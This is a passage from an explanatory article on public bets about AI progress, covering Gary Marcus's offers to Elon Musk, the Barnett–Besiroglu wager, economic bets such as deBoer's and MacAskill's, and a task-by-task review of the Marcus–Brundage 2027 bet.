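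His explanation that the errors came from limits inherent in language models looks weaker. Having a language model rewrite the prompts more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's overall score, and if those limits were the cause, giving a language model more of the work should not have helped much. The gain was largest on hidden calculations, where a language model can choose the number on each die before the drawing begins, so much of the difficulty there must have been in the image generator. One of Alexander's readers had suspected this in 2025, after asking the language model Claude to write code for a watch showing 3:20 and getting a nearly perfect result. Rewriting did not help with space and perspective, however, and even GPT-6 Astra met every requirement on only about a quarter of those prompts.

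Marcus could still claim some credit for the success of drawing by program, which resembles the hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems that he has long recommended. A program manipulates explicit symbols, so a loop written to draw 35 objects will draw exactly 35. A scaling proponent would point out that a neural network wrote the program. The pictures drawn by program were also rated less attractive, with an average of 4.61 out of 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

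## What other bets have been offered or made, and how did they end?

Several of the bets Marcus offered had no takers. The best known were his offers to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, who tweeted in late May 2022 that AGI would most likely exist by 2029.

### Marcus's offers to Elon Musk

In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that Musk was wrong. He pointed out that Musk had said in 2015 that self-driving cars were two years away, and had said much the same every year since. He repeated his complaint that deep learning fails in unusual situations, for which there is little data. He also doubted that seven years was enough to invent the missing techniques and turn them into working products.

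To make "AGI" specific enough to bet on, Marcus adapted five predictions that he and Davis had just written. He predicted that in 2029 AI would still not be able to:

1. watch a movie and explain accurately who the characters are, what they want and why they are in conflict
2. read a novel and reliably answer the same kinds of questions, including ones that go beyond the literal text
3. work as a competent cook in any kitchen
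4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description or by talking with a non-expert, without just joining existing libraries together
5. take any proof from the mathematical literature, written in ordinary language, and convert it into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three, because three separate systems would not be general. Most readers had probably assumed this, but the original offer did not say it, and the addition makes the bet harder to win for anyone on Musk's side.

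The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake, and other supporters raised the total to $500,000 within days. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on his website. Some people who expected AGI also thought the terms were reasonable. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said he was happy with Marcus's definition of AGI, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel said that passing the tests would be real progress. Musk did not reply.

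Nobody has formally judged the five tasks, since the bet had no taker and 2029 is still years away. Only cooking requires a body, so an AI without one could still win. The other four tasks are also among the ten in Marcus's bet with Brundage. The proof task looks closest to done, because by late 2026 AI systems were writing long formal proofs that a computer could check. The coding task is harder to judge, since ordinary tests can't show that a program has no bugs.

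AI is further behind at cooking. In *Links For February 2026*, Alexander (2026) mentions a METR employee's estimate that Claude had a "time horizon" of 1.6 minutes at making coffee. A time horizon is how long a person needs to do tasks that an AI completes about half the time. The estimate is informal and nearly a year old, but making coffee is much easier than working as a cook.

In 2024 Musk made a bolder guess, that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that he offered to bet $1 million against this, and that an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the stake to $10 million. The Wall Street Journal asked Musk's staff about the offer and got no answer.

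Marcus wrote a few days later that in Musk's place he wouldn't take the bet either. He read the forecast as requiring AI to do any intellectual work that any human could do, so he and Hankejh could win by finding one kind that the best people could do and AI could not. His examples included mastering a new video game within hours, writing a legal brief without inventing any cases, and making a Nobel-caliber discovery. Others, such as cleaning unfamiliar houses and riding a mountain bike through a forest, require a body, so they don't test the forecast as he read it.

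Marcus would almost certainly have won. In February 2026, after the deadline had passed, even Alexander gave the early 2030s as his median date for AGI. But a win would have been weak evidence for Marcus's view of deep learning, because most scaling proponents could also have found one thing that AI still did worse than the best humans. His 2022 offer was a better test, since he would have lost if AI managed three of five tasks.

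### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven conditions

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* in reply to a forum post. The post gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and it called on leaders of the effective altruism movement to sound the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu said this was strongly overstated. They listed seven events and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would happen by a given date.

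Two people took the offer. Tomás B. bet $500 against Barnett and Besiroglu's $500, with a deadline of January 1, 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500, with a deadline of January 1, 2030. To break even on average, Barnett and Besiroglu needed a 50% chance of winning the first bet and a 25% chance of winning the second.

Barnett later reviewed each condition and was shocked by how poorly he had chosen most of them. The table gives his comments and each condition's status when the 2026 deadline passed. Nobody formally judged the full list, so most of the last column relies on a reader's informal count from about three years after the offer.

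| Condition | Barnett's later comment | Position at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge | Guessing scores 25%, so 80% need not show much skill | Counted as met |
| A training run using over 10^30 operations, or hardware that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices | The existing trend would easily have reached this | Not judged |
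| Over 90% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only standard methods | Counted as met |
| Over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, solved on the first try | Programs could pass the test's checks without being correct | Counted as met |
| Gold at the Olympiad, by Christiano's criteria | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty | Met in July 2025 |
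| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away, taking less than 120% of a person's time | Probably still right | Counted as not met |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than this in a lifetime | Counted as not met |

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, readers pointed out that its average MMLU score was above 80%. Barnett replied that the bet required more than 80% on every subject, and that OpenAI might not have published those scores. One reader thought a £900 million computer planned by the British government might satisfy the $1 billion condition, but Barnett said that had to be the cost of a single training run, not of the computer.

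Barnett changed his mind mainly because of MATH. The test's creators had described it as difficult, and the previous best score was 6.9%. In June 2022, two months after the offer, Google's Minerva model scored about 50%. Barnett then downloaded the problems for the first time and found that an ordinary algebra program could solve some of them. He also learned that the 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, already an old model.

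He now gave himself a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet and a 25% chance of winning the 2030 one. At those probabilities, his expected gain from each bet had fallen to zero. In November he said he would probably lose. He conceded on March 16, 2023, and Besiroglu conceded on December 23. One of the winners reported that both men had paid.

These concessions were forecasts, since no AI had yet won gold at the Olympiad or scored 90% on MATH. Barnett conceded partly because he didn't want to spend years listening to people declare victory early. He was right to expect a loss. The Olympiad medal and any one other condition were enough for him to lose, and by the informal count AI had met three others by the 2026 deadline.

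People who did not bet also made forecasts in the comments under the offer. One reader thought all seven events would happen by 2024, which was too early for the Olympiad medal and the robot. Another, who worked with robots, predicted that AI would not meet the MMLU, MATH, APPS or Olympiad conditions even by 2030. This was a worse forecast than Barnett's, whose bet allowed for one of the seven events to happen.

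Barnett mainly concluded that the tests were easy. Tomás B. argued that Barnett should learn more than this from his mistake, because much of the ability that surprised him had already existed in 2022. A reader who expected to win proposed replacing MATH with a harder condition and betting again. Barnett declined, saying he had been too careless the first time and didn't want to research a replacement.

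He moved his median date for AGI from about 2030 to 2025 if AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant radically transforming human life. He still saw a large gap between AI that passes tests and AI that changes the economy, since regulation or war could slow AI's spread. Losing the bet did not refute that reason for expecting slower change, because all but two of the conditions concerned tests or spending on computers.

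### A second skeptic concedes

In 2026, a researcher named Cole conceded another forum bet, about METR's time horizons, to an opponent named Daniel. Cole worked on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. In 2025 he suspected that much of the recent progress in language models was an illusion, because developers were fitting the models to benchmarks. He expected this to show up in METR's measurements before the models could handle tasks that take a person eight hours.

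By late 2025 he had largely changed his mind, writing that he had underestimated how far reasoning models could scale. He had especially doubted that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, would succeed with the same techniques as text prediction. He now thought AI companies could reliably turn money into new abilities by training transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

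By the time METR's score for Claude Opus 4.6 appeared, Cole had expected to lose for a couple of months, but the size of the score still surprised him. He now thought very short timelines were more likely than not, and planned to move to research that would produce results sooner. Daniel asked him to donate the winnings to GiveDirectly.

Cole's reversal is better evidence about the wider debate than Barnett's, because Cole said which beliefs about deep learning had been wrong. But he said the METR score was not the main reason he changed his mind. He had been watching the models improve in general. At the end of 2025 he still saw weaknesses, such as trouble with long sequences of decisions in video games and a lack of convincing original ideas.

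### What does it mean when someone refuses a bet?

In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) argued that Musk should take the bet if he believed his forecasts, and otherwise admit that they were "little more than off-the-cuff hunches". At equal stakes, anyone who thinks AGI by 2029 is more likely than not should expect to gain from a bet on it, provided they think the bet's conditions are just as likely to be met.

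But Musk had other reasons to ignore the offer. Wadhwa and Marcus called half a million dollars "chump change" for him, and accepting would have given his critics publicity. When he was offered a larger bet in 2024, traders on a prediction market opened by one of Marcus's readers put the chance that he would not take it at 93%.

An event that people expect whatever the truth may be is weak evidence. Suppose Musk would ignore such an offer nine times out of ten if he believed his forecast, and every time if he did not. His silence would then favor the second possibility by a Bayes factor of

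100% ÷ 90% ≈ 1.11, or about 0.15 bits

This would barely change an observer's opinion. The observer would learn more about Marcus from the offer itself, since he was prepared to lose a sum he described as real money to him.

People also refuse bets because they agree with the other side, as Alexander did when Marcus offered to find errors in GPT-4, or because the odds are wrong for them. To take Barnett and Besiroglu's bet for 2030, a person needed to think there was at least a 75% chance that two or more of the listed events would happen. The post they were answering had claimed only a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous. The listed events were easier to achieve than that, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a critic was right that a person could believe the post and still refuse the bet. The even-money bet for 2026 was easier to accept, though it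 required the events to happen sooner.

Some people refuse to bet money at all. The reader who predicted that AI would fail most of the seven conditions agreed almost completely with Barnett and Besiroglu. This reader turned down another reader's offer of a bet at three to one, but didn't withdraw any of the forecasts. Tomás B. noted that nobody else had taken the even-money bet for 2026, which might have been a warning that he was wrong, but he won.

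The winner of a bet about catastrophe may not live to collect, a problem Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into. Even a winner who survives may have little use for the money if AI has transformed the economy. Someone who expects this should prefer to spend the money now, and several readers objected that Barnett and Besiroglu were asking such people to lock it up for years.

One solution is to pay the pessimist first. The economist Bryan Caplan did this in a bet with Yudkowsky about the end of the world. Caplan paid at the start, and Yudkowsky must pay him if the world still exists on January 1, 2030. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a similar arrangement. Colbourn received €10,000 and has to pay back 200% of it, plus inflation, if AI has not killed everyone by the end of 2027. If *p* is the chance that it does, his average gain in euros, ignoring interest and inflation,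 is

10,000 − 20,000(1 − *p*)

This is zero when *p* is 50%. The bet is also a loan, and Colbourn explained that he had no stable income and couldn't borrow from a bank. A person in that position might accept the bet without the very pessimistic forecast it seems to require, so accepting a bet doesn't always reveal what someone believes.

### Bets on the economy

In February 2026 Freddie deBoer, a writer and former academic, offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would remain "normal" until February 14, 2029. In a passage Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer says he chose the economy because official figures for jobs, wages and output are more or less objective, while people can keep changing what they mean by AGI.

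Unlike the bets on pictures or mathematics, economic bets do not directly test what AI can do. An AI may be able to do an accountant's work before any company trusts it to, and the law may still require a human signature. Employment would then stay the same even though the skeptics were wrong about the technology. A war or a financial crisis could also raise unemployment even if AI played no part. Under deBoer's terms, a change counted whatever its cause.

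Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists his 17 conditions. He would win only if all of them held.

| Subject | Conditions for deBoer to win |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Unemployment is at most 18%; at least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labor force; no official occupational category has lost half its jobs |
| Growth | Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level; productivity growth has not exceeded 8% in any year or 20% over three years |
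| Prices and shares | Inflation averages between −2% and 18% a year; the S&P 500 share index is between 60% below and 225% above its starting level |
| Companies | The median profit margin in the Fortune 500 is between 2% and 35%; the five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500's value |
| Office work | Employment in professional and business services has fallen by at most 35%; combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers has fallen by at most 45%; the median real wage in computing and mathematics has fallen by at most 60%; college graduates still earn at least 30% more than people with only a high school diploma |
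| Inequality | The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is below 0.60; the top 1% receive less than 35% of income; the top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth; median household income has not fallen by more than 40% relative to the mean |

Most of these limits are very wide. Growth of 10% a year for three years would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it would total about 33%, which is within deBoer's limit. One trader objected that deBoer would win the bet in that case, even though such growth would support Alexander's view of AI.

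DeBoer could also lose for a trivial reason. He did not say whether an "occupational category" was a broad group, such as all healthcare support, or a single occupation. Traders pointed to interpreters and translators, who might lose half their jobs without much effect on the rest of the economy. On Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal*, which had a separate price for each condition, this one stood at 71%. The chance that all 17 would hold was 61% in February 2026. If they were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of

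0.61^(1/17) ≈ 97%

A collapse would break many of the conditions at once, and the jobs condition is much weaker than the rest, so the conditions are neither independent nor equally likely. But the calculation shows how 17 fairly safe predictions can add up to a risky bet.

Alexander said his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s, and that effects this large might take a few more years. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) quotes his reply that he would accept the same bet for 2036. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) reports that deBoer saw this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. The two had not agreed on a bet when deBoer gave that interview on February 18.

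DeBoer's complaint was stronger against people like Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, who had predicted days earlier that AI would fully automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months. Someone who believed this should have found a three-year bet attractive. Alexander had given a later date, so his refusal was consistent with his stated beliefs. DeBoer had some reason for suspicion, since Alexander was associated with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. In his February links, Alexander wrote that the group behind it had moved most of its forecasts back by three to five years. He also explained that the scenario had described the single most likely course of events, which came earlier than the group's median dates.

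The counteroffer would not have worked without new limits. Over ten years, growth of 35% is only about 3.05% a year:

1.35^(1/10) ≈ 1.0305

DeBoer would then lose if the economy grew slightly faster than that, even though such growth would not be a revolution. He and Alexander would have had to renegotiate most of the numbers.

Other forecasters agreed on a bet in August 2026 by choosing a single measure, inflation-adjusted US output per person. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet a total of $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if the measure grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. At these stakes, both sides break even on average if the probability of that growth is 20%.

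The bettors settled the wording in public over two days. They compare each quarter with the highest earlier level, leaving out the most recent year:

output per person in quarter *Q* ≥ 1.15 × the highest level up to quarter *Q* − 4

This prevents a rebound from a deep recession from counting as explosive growth. The bettors also agreed to count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. If the first figures show growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions will not change the result. They will adjust the payments for inflation.

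MacAskill's side can win as soon as one quarter qualifies, while Moll's can't win until early 2034. This bet is much harder for believers in fast change to win than deBoer's. Growth of 12% a year for three years would exceed deBoer's limit on GDP but would not meet this bet's 15% condition.

Caplan has made a longer bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for good or bad. Caplan expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the conditions he bet on occur by the end of 2044.

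A smaller group of bets concerns the AI industry itself. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet between Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) with a deadline at the end of 2026. Remmelt wins $25,000 if there is a crash and loses $5,000 if there is not, so he breaks even if the chance of a crash is 16.7%. A crash requires at least two of three things: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, or Nvidia's data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter before the deadline. Because these figures measure customer spending, a fall in share prices would not count, and neither would a failure of larger models to improve if customers kept buying them.

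| Offer or bet | Other side | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and supporters: AI will do fewer than three of five tasks | Offered to Musk | 2029 | Musk did not take it |
| Marcus and Hankejh: no AI smarter than any human | Offered to Musk | End of 2025 | Musk did not take it; Marcus's side would almost certainly have won |
| Barnett and Besiroglu: no more than one of seven events | Tomás B. | January 1, 2026 | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
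| The same seven events | Nathan Helm-Burger | January 1, 2030 | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
| Cole: slower progress on METR's time horizons | Daniel | — | Cole conceded in 2026 |
| Caplan: the world will not end | Yudkowsky | January 1, 2030 | Open |
| AI will not kill everyone | Greg Colbourn | End of 2027 | Open |
| DeBoer: the US economy will stay within 17 limits | Offered to Alexander | February 14, 2029 | Alexander proposed 2036; they had agreed on no bet by February 18 |
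| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen: 15% growth within a year | Moll and Ho | End of 2033 | Open |
| Karnofsky: dramatic economic change, good or bad | Caplan | End of 2044 | Open |
| Remmelt: the AI market will crash | Marcus (not Gary Marcus) | End of 2026 | Deadline not yet reached |

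## Who is winning the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage on AI in 2027?

When Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made their bet on December 30, 2024, most forecasters expected Marcus to win. By December 2026 the bet had become close, mainly because AI had made mathematical discoveries that few people had expected so soon. The result may depend on whether the judges count those discoveries as science.

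Marcus had offered similar bets before, including the ones Musk ignored. Brundage had worked at OpenAI for six years, most recently as an adviser on readiness for AGI. He expected very rapid progress, but he was not sure the speed was good and thought there should be "brakes".

### The terms

Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus then gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general, the "G" in AGI.

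Marcus and Brundage took the tasks from two lists that Marcus had published in 2023 and 2024. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because advances in hardware are hard to predict and Brundage had followed robotics less closely. They wrote that ordinary adults can do four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a film, that two need a human expert, and that four push the most proficient people to their limits. The last four are writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries, and converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

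A panel of judges acceptable to both Marcus and Brundage will decide the result, but their post names no members. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. They must determine whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, which the bettors put at about $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of work. A task can therefore count even if no company has tried it, for instance because it would be unprofitable. Using ten completely separate systems for the tasks would not be enough, but developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, since, as Marcus and Brundage pointed out, nobody expects a person to write a great screenplay without ever having seen a film.

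The feasibility rule helps Brundage, but it may be hard to apply. Testing all ten tasks up to the suggested limit would cost $10 million in computing power, more than 450 times the money at stake. The judges will probably have to rely on what companies and researchers have already shown.

### Two changes to the tasks

Marcus and Brundage changed two of the tasks after they made the bet. One was to write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations, which are facts that a model invents. They added that both must match New York Times obituaries in length and quality. The task is now harder because a model can't pass with a few safe sentences, and a longer text contains more facts that could be wrong.

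The other change was to the proof task, which originally covered arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about its structure and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had devised it. Marcus and Brundage do not specify these concerns, but the revision suggests that the task required translating too much earlier mathematics. Most published proofs rely on earlier theorems, which rely on others in turn. A computer can check the new proof only after someone has translated all of them, which might mean thousands of pages.

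In the revised version, the judges test an AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and it must convert all 20 to pass. The proofs may use only theorems and definitions that are in existing libraries of formal mathematics, or that a reader can trace back to them within a fixed number of extra pages. Marcus and Brundage have not yet announced that number.

The revision made the papers easier, but a perfect score is a strict standard. If a system succeeded on 95% of such papers, its chance of converting all 20 would be

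0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

It would need to succeed on about 96.6% of them to have an even chance. The judges have the final say, so they could still forgive a single failure.

### What do the odds say about Brundage's confidence?

Brundage risked $20,000 to win $2,000, so his break-even probability is

20,000 ÷ 22,000 ≈ 91%

Marcus needs only a 9% chance of winning to break even, so the odds reveal little about how confident he was.

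The odds are weaker evidence than they seem that Brundage was at least 91% confident, because he and Marcus also pledged to donate their own stakes even if they win. Charities will get $20,000 from Brundage and $2,000 from Marcus in either case, and the winner will choose which ones.

This weakens the evidence because Brundage may like Marcus's charity too. Suppose he would otherwise have given $20,000 to his own favorite, and that he thinks a dollar for Marcus's choice does *v* times as much good as a dollar for his. If *p* is his chance of winning, the bet is worth taking when

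22,000*p* + 22,000*v*(1 − *p*) > 20,000

If Brundage thinks Marcus's charity would waste the money, *v* is zero and he still needs a 91% chance of winning. He needs 82% if *v* is 0.5, and only 55% if *v* is 0.8. Marcus and Brundage wrote that they were betting to contribute to public discussion, not for financial gain, so Brundage might have accepted the same terms even if he had been somewhat less confident.

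His direct forecasts are better evidence of what he believed. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts, quotes him as expecting, "very roughly", something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. Anyone who expects that should also expect AI to manage most of the ten tasks.

### Why eight out of ten is hard

Most of the difficulty comes from the tasks about books, screenplays and scientific discoveries. Brundage needs one of these three even if AI can do the other seven. When Marcus and Brundage published the bet, one reader thought these tasks went well beyond AGI and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal. Another offered to join Marcus's side even if Brundage needed only six or seven tasks.

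Suppose AI has a 95% chance of doing each of the seven easier tasks and a 30% chance of doing each of the three hard ones, and that the results are independent. Brundage wins if AI does all seven easier tasks and at least one hard one, six and at least two, or five and all three. Adding these chances gives

0.698 × 0.657 + 0.257 × 0.216 + 0.041 × 0.027 ≈ 52%

This is far below the 91% that Brundage needs to break even. If the seven easier tasks were certain, the chance *q* of each hard task would have to satisfy

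1 − (1 − *q*)³ = 0.91

which makes *q* about 55%. If the easier tasks stay at 95% each, *q* has to be about 73%.

The results are unlikely to be independent, since a model that can write an excellent novel can probably also write a good screenplay. This lowers Brundage's chance of winning, because he needs AI to do only one of the hard tasks and gains little if it does all three. If AI had a 30% chance of doing all three and otherwise did none, his overall chance would fall from 52% to about 30%.

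### The ten tasks in December 2026

The most important new evidence is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture on which Christiano and Yudkowsky had once considered betting. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. The proof is relevant to several of the ten tasks.

| Task | Evidence that AI can do it | Evidence against, or still missing |
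|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the characters and plot | AI can probably answer the same kinds of questions about novels | A film also requires AI to interpret pictures, sound and comic timing |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what it only implies | One reviewer thought AI could perhaps do this by the end of 2025 | The answers must be reliable, and the terms set no error rate |
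| Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality | Developers can have a model check its own sources | Marcus reported that models still hallucinated at the end of 2025 |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of new games, rose from under 1% to 100% during 2026 | The 100% score used a special setup, and the games are small |
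| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Software can look up every case that a brief cites | A single invented case means failure |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | The Riemann proof has 17 million lines, and a computer checked them all | Few users can describe what they want as exactly as a theorem does |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and non-fiction with little or no human help | Accusers say that AI wrote two acclaimed works of fiction | Nobody has proved it, and one of the authors denies it |
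| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help | AI can write simple story games | These are far below the required standard |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help | AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and found a fast algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT | A mathematician guided the Riemann proof, and no Nobel Prize exists for mathematics |
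| Convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Claude and Alpöge wrote the Riemann proof in such a form | Nobody has reported a score of 20 out of 20 on the required kind of papers |

### Films, novels and factual writing

AI is probably closest to an undisputed pass on novels. *2025 in AI predictions* reviewed the tasks at the end of 2025 and listed only this one as something AI could perhaps do. Models have improved a good deal since then.

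The same cautious answer about a film could satisfy one judge and fail with another, a problem that readers discussed under the bet. In *No Country for Old Men*, the killer Anton Chigurh visits a woman at her home, and the film does not show whether he kills her. One of the bettors replied that a great answer would be "hard to say", followed by considerations on each side. A reader said the answer was obvious, since Chigurh looks at the soles of his shoes as he leaves, presumably for blood. By that reader's standard, an AI that missed the clue was certainly not AGI.

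Obituaries and legal briefs mainly test whether a model makes things up. Reviewing 2025 in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus wrote that GPT-5 had not solved hallucinations. One reader of the bet had judged these two tasks the ones AI was most likely to complete, if developers could build a check that catches errors before the user sees them. Such a check is easier to build for briefs, because software can look up each case, than for obituaries, whose facts may come from old newspapers and relatives who disagree. Still, the cost guide allows a million dollars of computing power per task, so developers could afford very thorough checking.

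Another reader objected that the terms do not mention repeatability, so one good brief might be a fluke. If a model invented a case in one brief out of five, a judge who read a single brief would have an 80% chance of finding no invented cases. With ten briefs, the chance would fall to about 11%. The judges therefore need to test many examples, but the terms set a number only for the proof task.

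### Code and video games

One reader complained that the coding task's threshold of 10,000 lines is a poor measure of difficulty. An operating system kernel is much harder to write than a copy of the blogging site Substack, and a line of one programming language can express far more than a line of another.

The Riemann proof is unusual evidence for this bet because a proof in Lean is also a computer program. At 17 million lines, it was probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and found every step valid. AI can therefore write enormous amounts of code without a mistake when a machine can check each line.

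Most software is different, since a non-expert who asks for a booking system cannot state its purpose as exactly as a theorem. In many bugs, a program does what the programmer wrote but not what the user wanted. *hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check of AI forecasts, gives a more ordinary example, its writer's prediction that AI would be able to make a simple visual novel, a story game in which the player chooses what happens next, from a one-paragraph description. Several games on the online store Steam were advertised as made almost entirely by AI. The writer suspected that people had made many corrections to most of these, but thought a good general-purpose agent could probably meet the target without corrections.

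For video games, the best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small original games. They have no instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. This closely matches the task's requirement to solve original puzzles in an unfamiliar world. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all of the games when the foundation released them in March, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

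By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The bet allows some tailoring, so the judges could accept the adapted setup.

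The remaining doubt is about "almost any new video game". A commercial game may last 50 hours and require quick reactions or the long sequences of decisions that Cole still saw as a weakness at the end of 2025. But the task requires an AI to master only the basics, and given the rise from under 1% to at least 79% in eight months, Brundage will probably win on this task.

### Converting proofs

Alpöge reports that he and Claude formalized their arguments "without assumptions", so they had to prove every result they used that wasn't already in mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Hundreds or perhaps thousands of people wrote mathlib's more than two million lines over several years. Alpöge also says the proof drew on far more mathematics than he had expected as a student. Anyone who can formalize that proof can probably formalize a typical paper whose sources are already in mathlib.

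The bet's test is still somewhat different. The AI has to start from papers that other people wrote, with gaps and phrases like "it is easy to see", and succeed on all 20, whereas Alpöge released no ordinary paper. A proof-checker confirms that each step follows, but someone also has to confirm that the formal theorem means the same as the paper's. Even so, this task now looks easier than writing a good obituary, although Marcus and Brundage placed it among the four tasks at the limit of human ability.

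### Books and screenplays

The best evidence about prize-worthy fiction comes from two scandals in the autumn of 2026. *Ghostwriting or Genius?* (Cordingley, 2026) describes one involving the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien, whose novel about a Haitian man's journey toward Canada topped the French bestseller list, won the Fnac novel prize and received rave reviews. An anonymous X account then used Pangram, a program that tries to detect AI writing, to claim that AI had written nearly all of the novel. On September 25, the academy that awards the Prix Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize, removed the novel from its shortlist. Orélien denies using AI.

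The second case is "The Blue Fighter", a short story that had won the Caine Prize for African writing. Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn’t It?* (2026) reports that Vauhini Vara, who has long investigated how AI affects writing, suggested in The Atlantic that the story's author had probably used AI.

Neither accusation shows that AI can write at this level, since detectors make mistakes and Orélien may well be telling the truth. Even if an accuser were right, nobody would know how much a person planned, selected or rewrote. The task requires "little or no human involvement", so the judges would need to see how the AI produced the book. It also requires both fiction and non-fiction, and Pulitzer-winning non-fiction often depends on years of interviews and archival research as well as good writing.

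One reader of the bet proposed a blind test for books and screenplays, to keep judges from marking a work down merely because AI wrote it. The judges would read works they had never seen before and say which ones AI had written. An AI's work would pass if they placed it among the prize-winning human ones. The bet's terms allow such a test but don't require it.

There is little evidence that AI is close to writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay. The visual novels in *hurtling through 2026* only had to be as good as the trashiest ones that people still buy. The screenwriter Paul Schrader predicted in 2025 that the first AI feature film was two years away, but a feature film doesn't need an Oscar-worthy script.

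### Does a theorem count as a Nobel-caliber discovery?

The discovery task requires an AI to make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries", also with little or no human involvement. It is now probably Brundage's best chance of an eighth success, though it looked the hardest to many readers.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had been working with Claude for months. He started from two very different ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then found dozens of surprising steps. For example, one step needed a chain of transformations, and for a sum with *X* terms Claude proposed a chain of length √*X*, which Alpöge thought would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He wrote that near the end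 "Claude far outpaced me".

Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*. He argued that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because Alpöge had given extensive guidance. He added that the result did not mean AGI had arrived, and that it depended on Lean and mathlib, which have no equivalent in fields like medicine. He compared it to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a great achievement that did not carry over to much else. His essay does not mention the bet.

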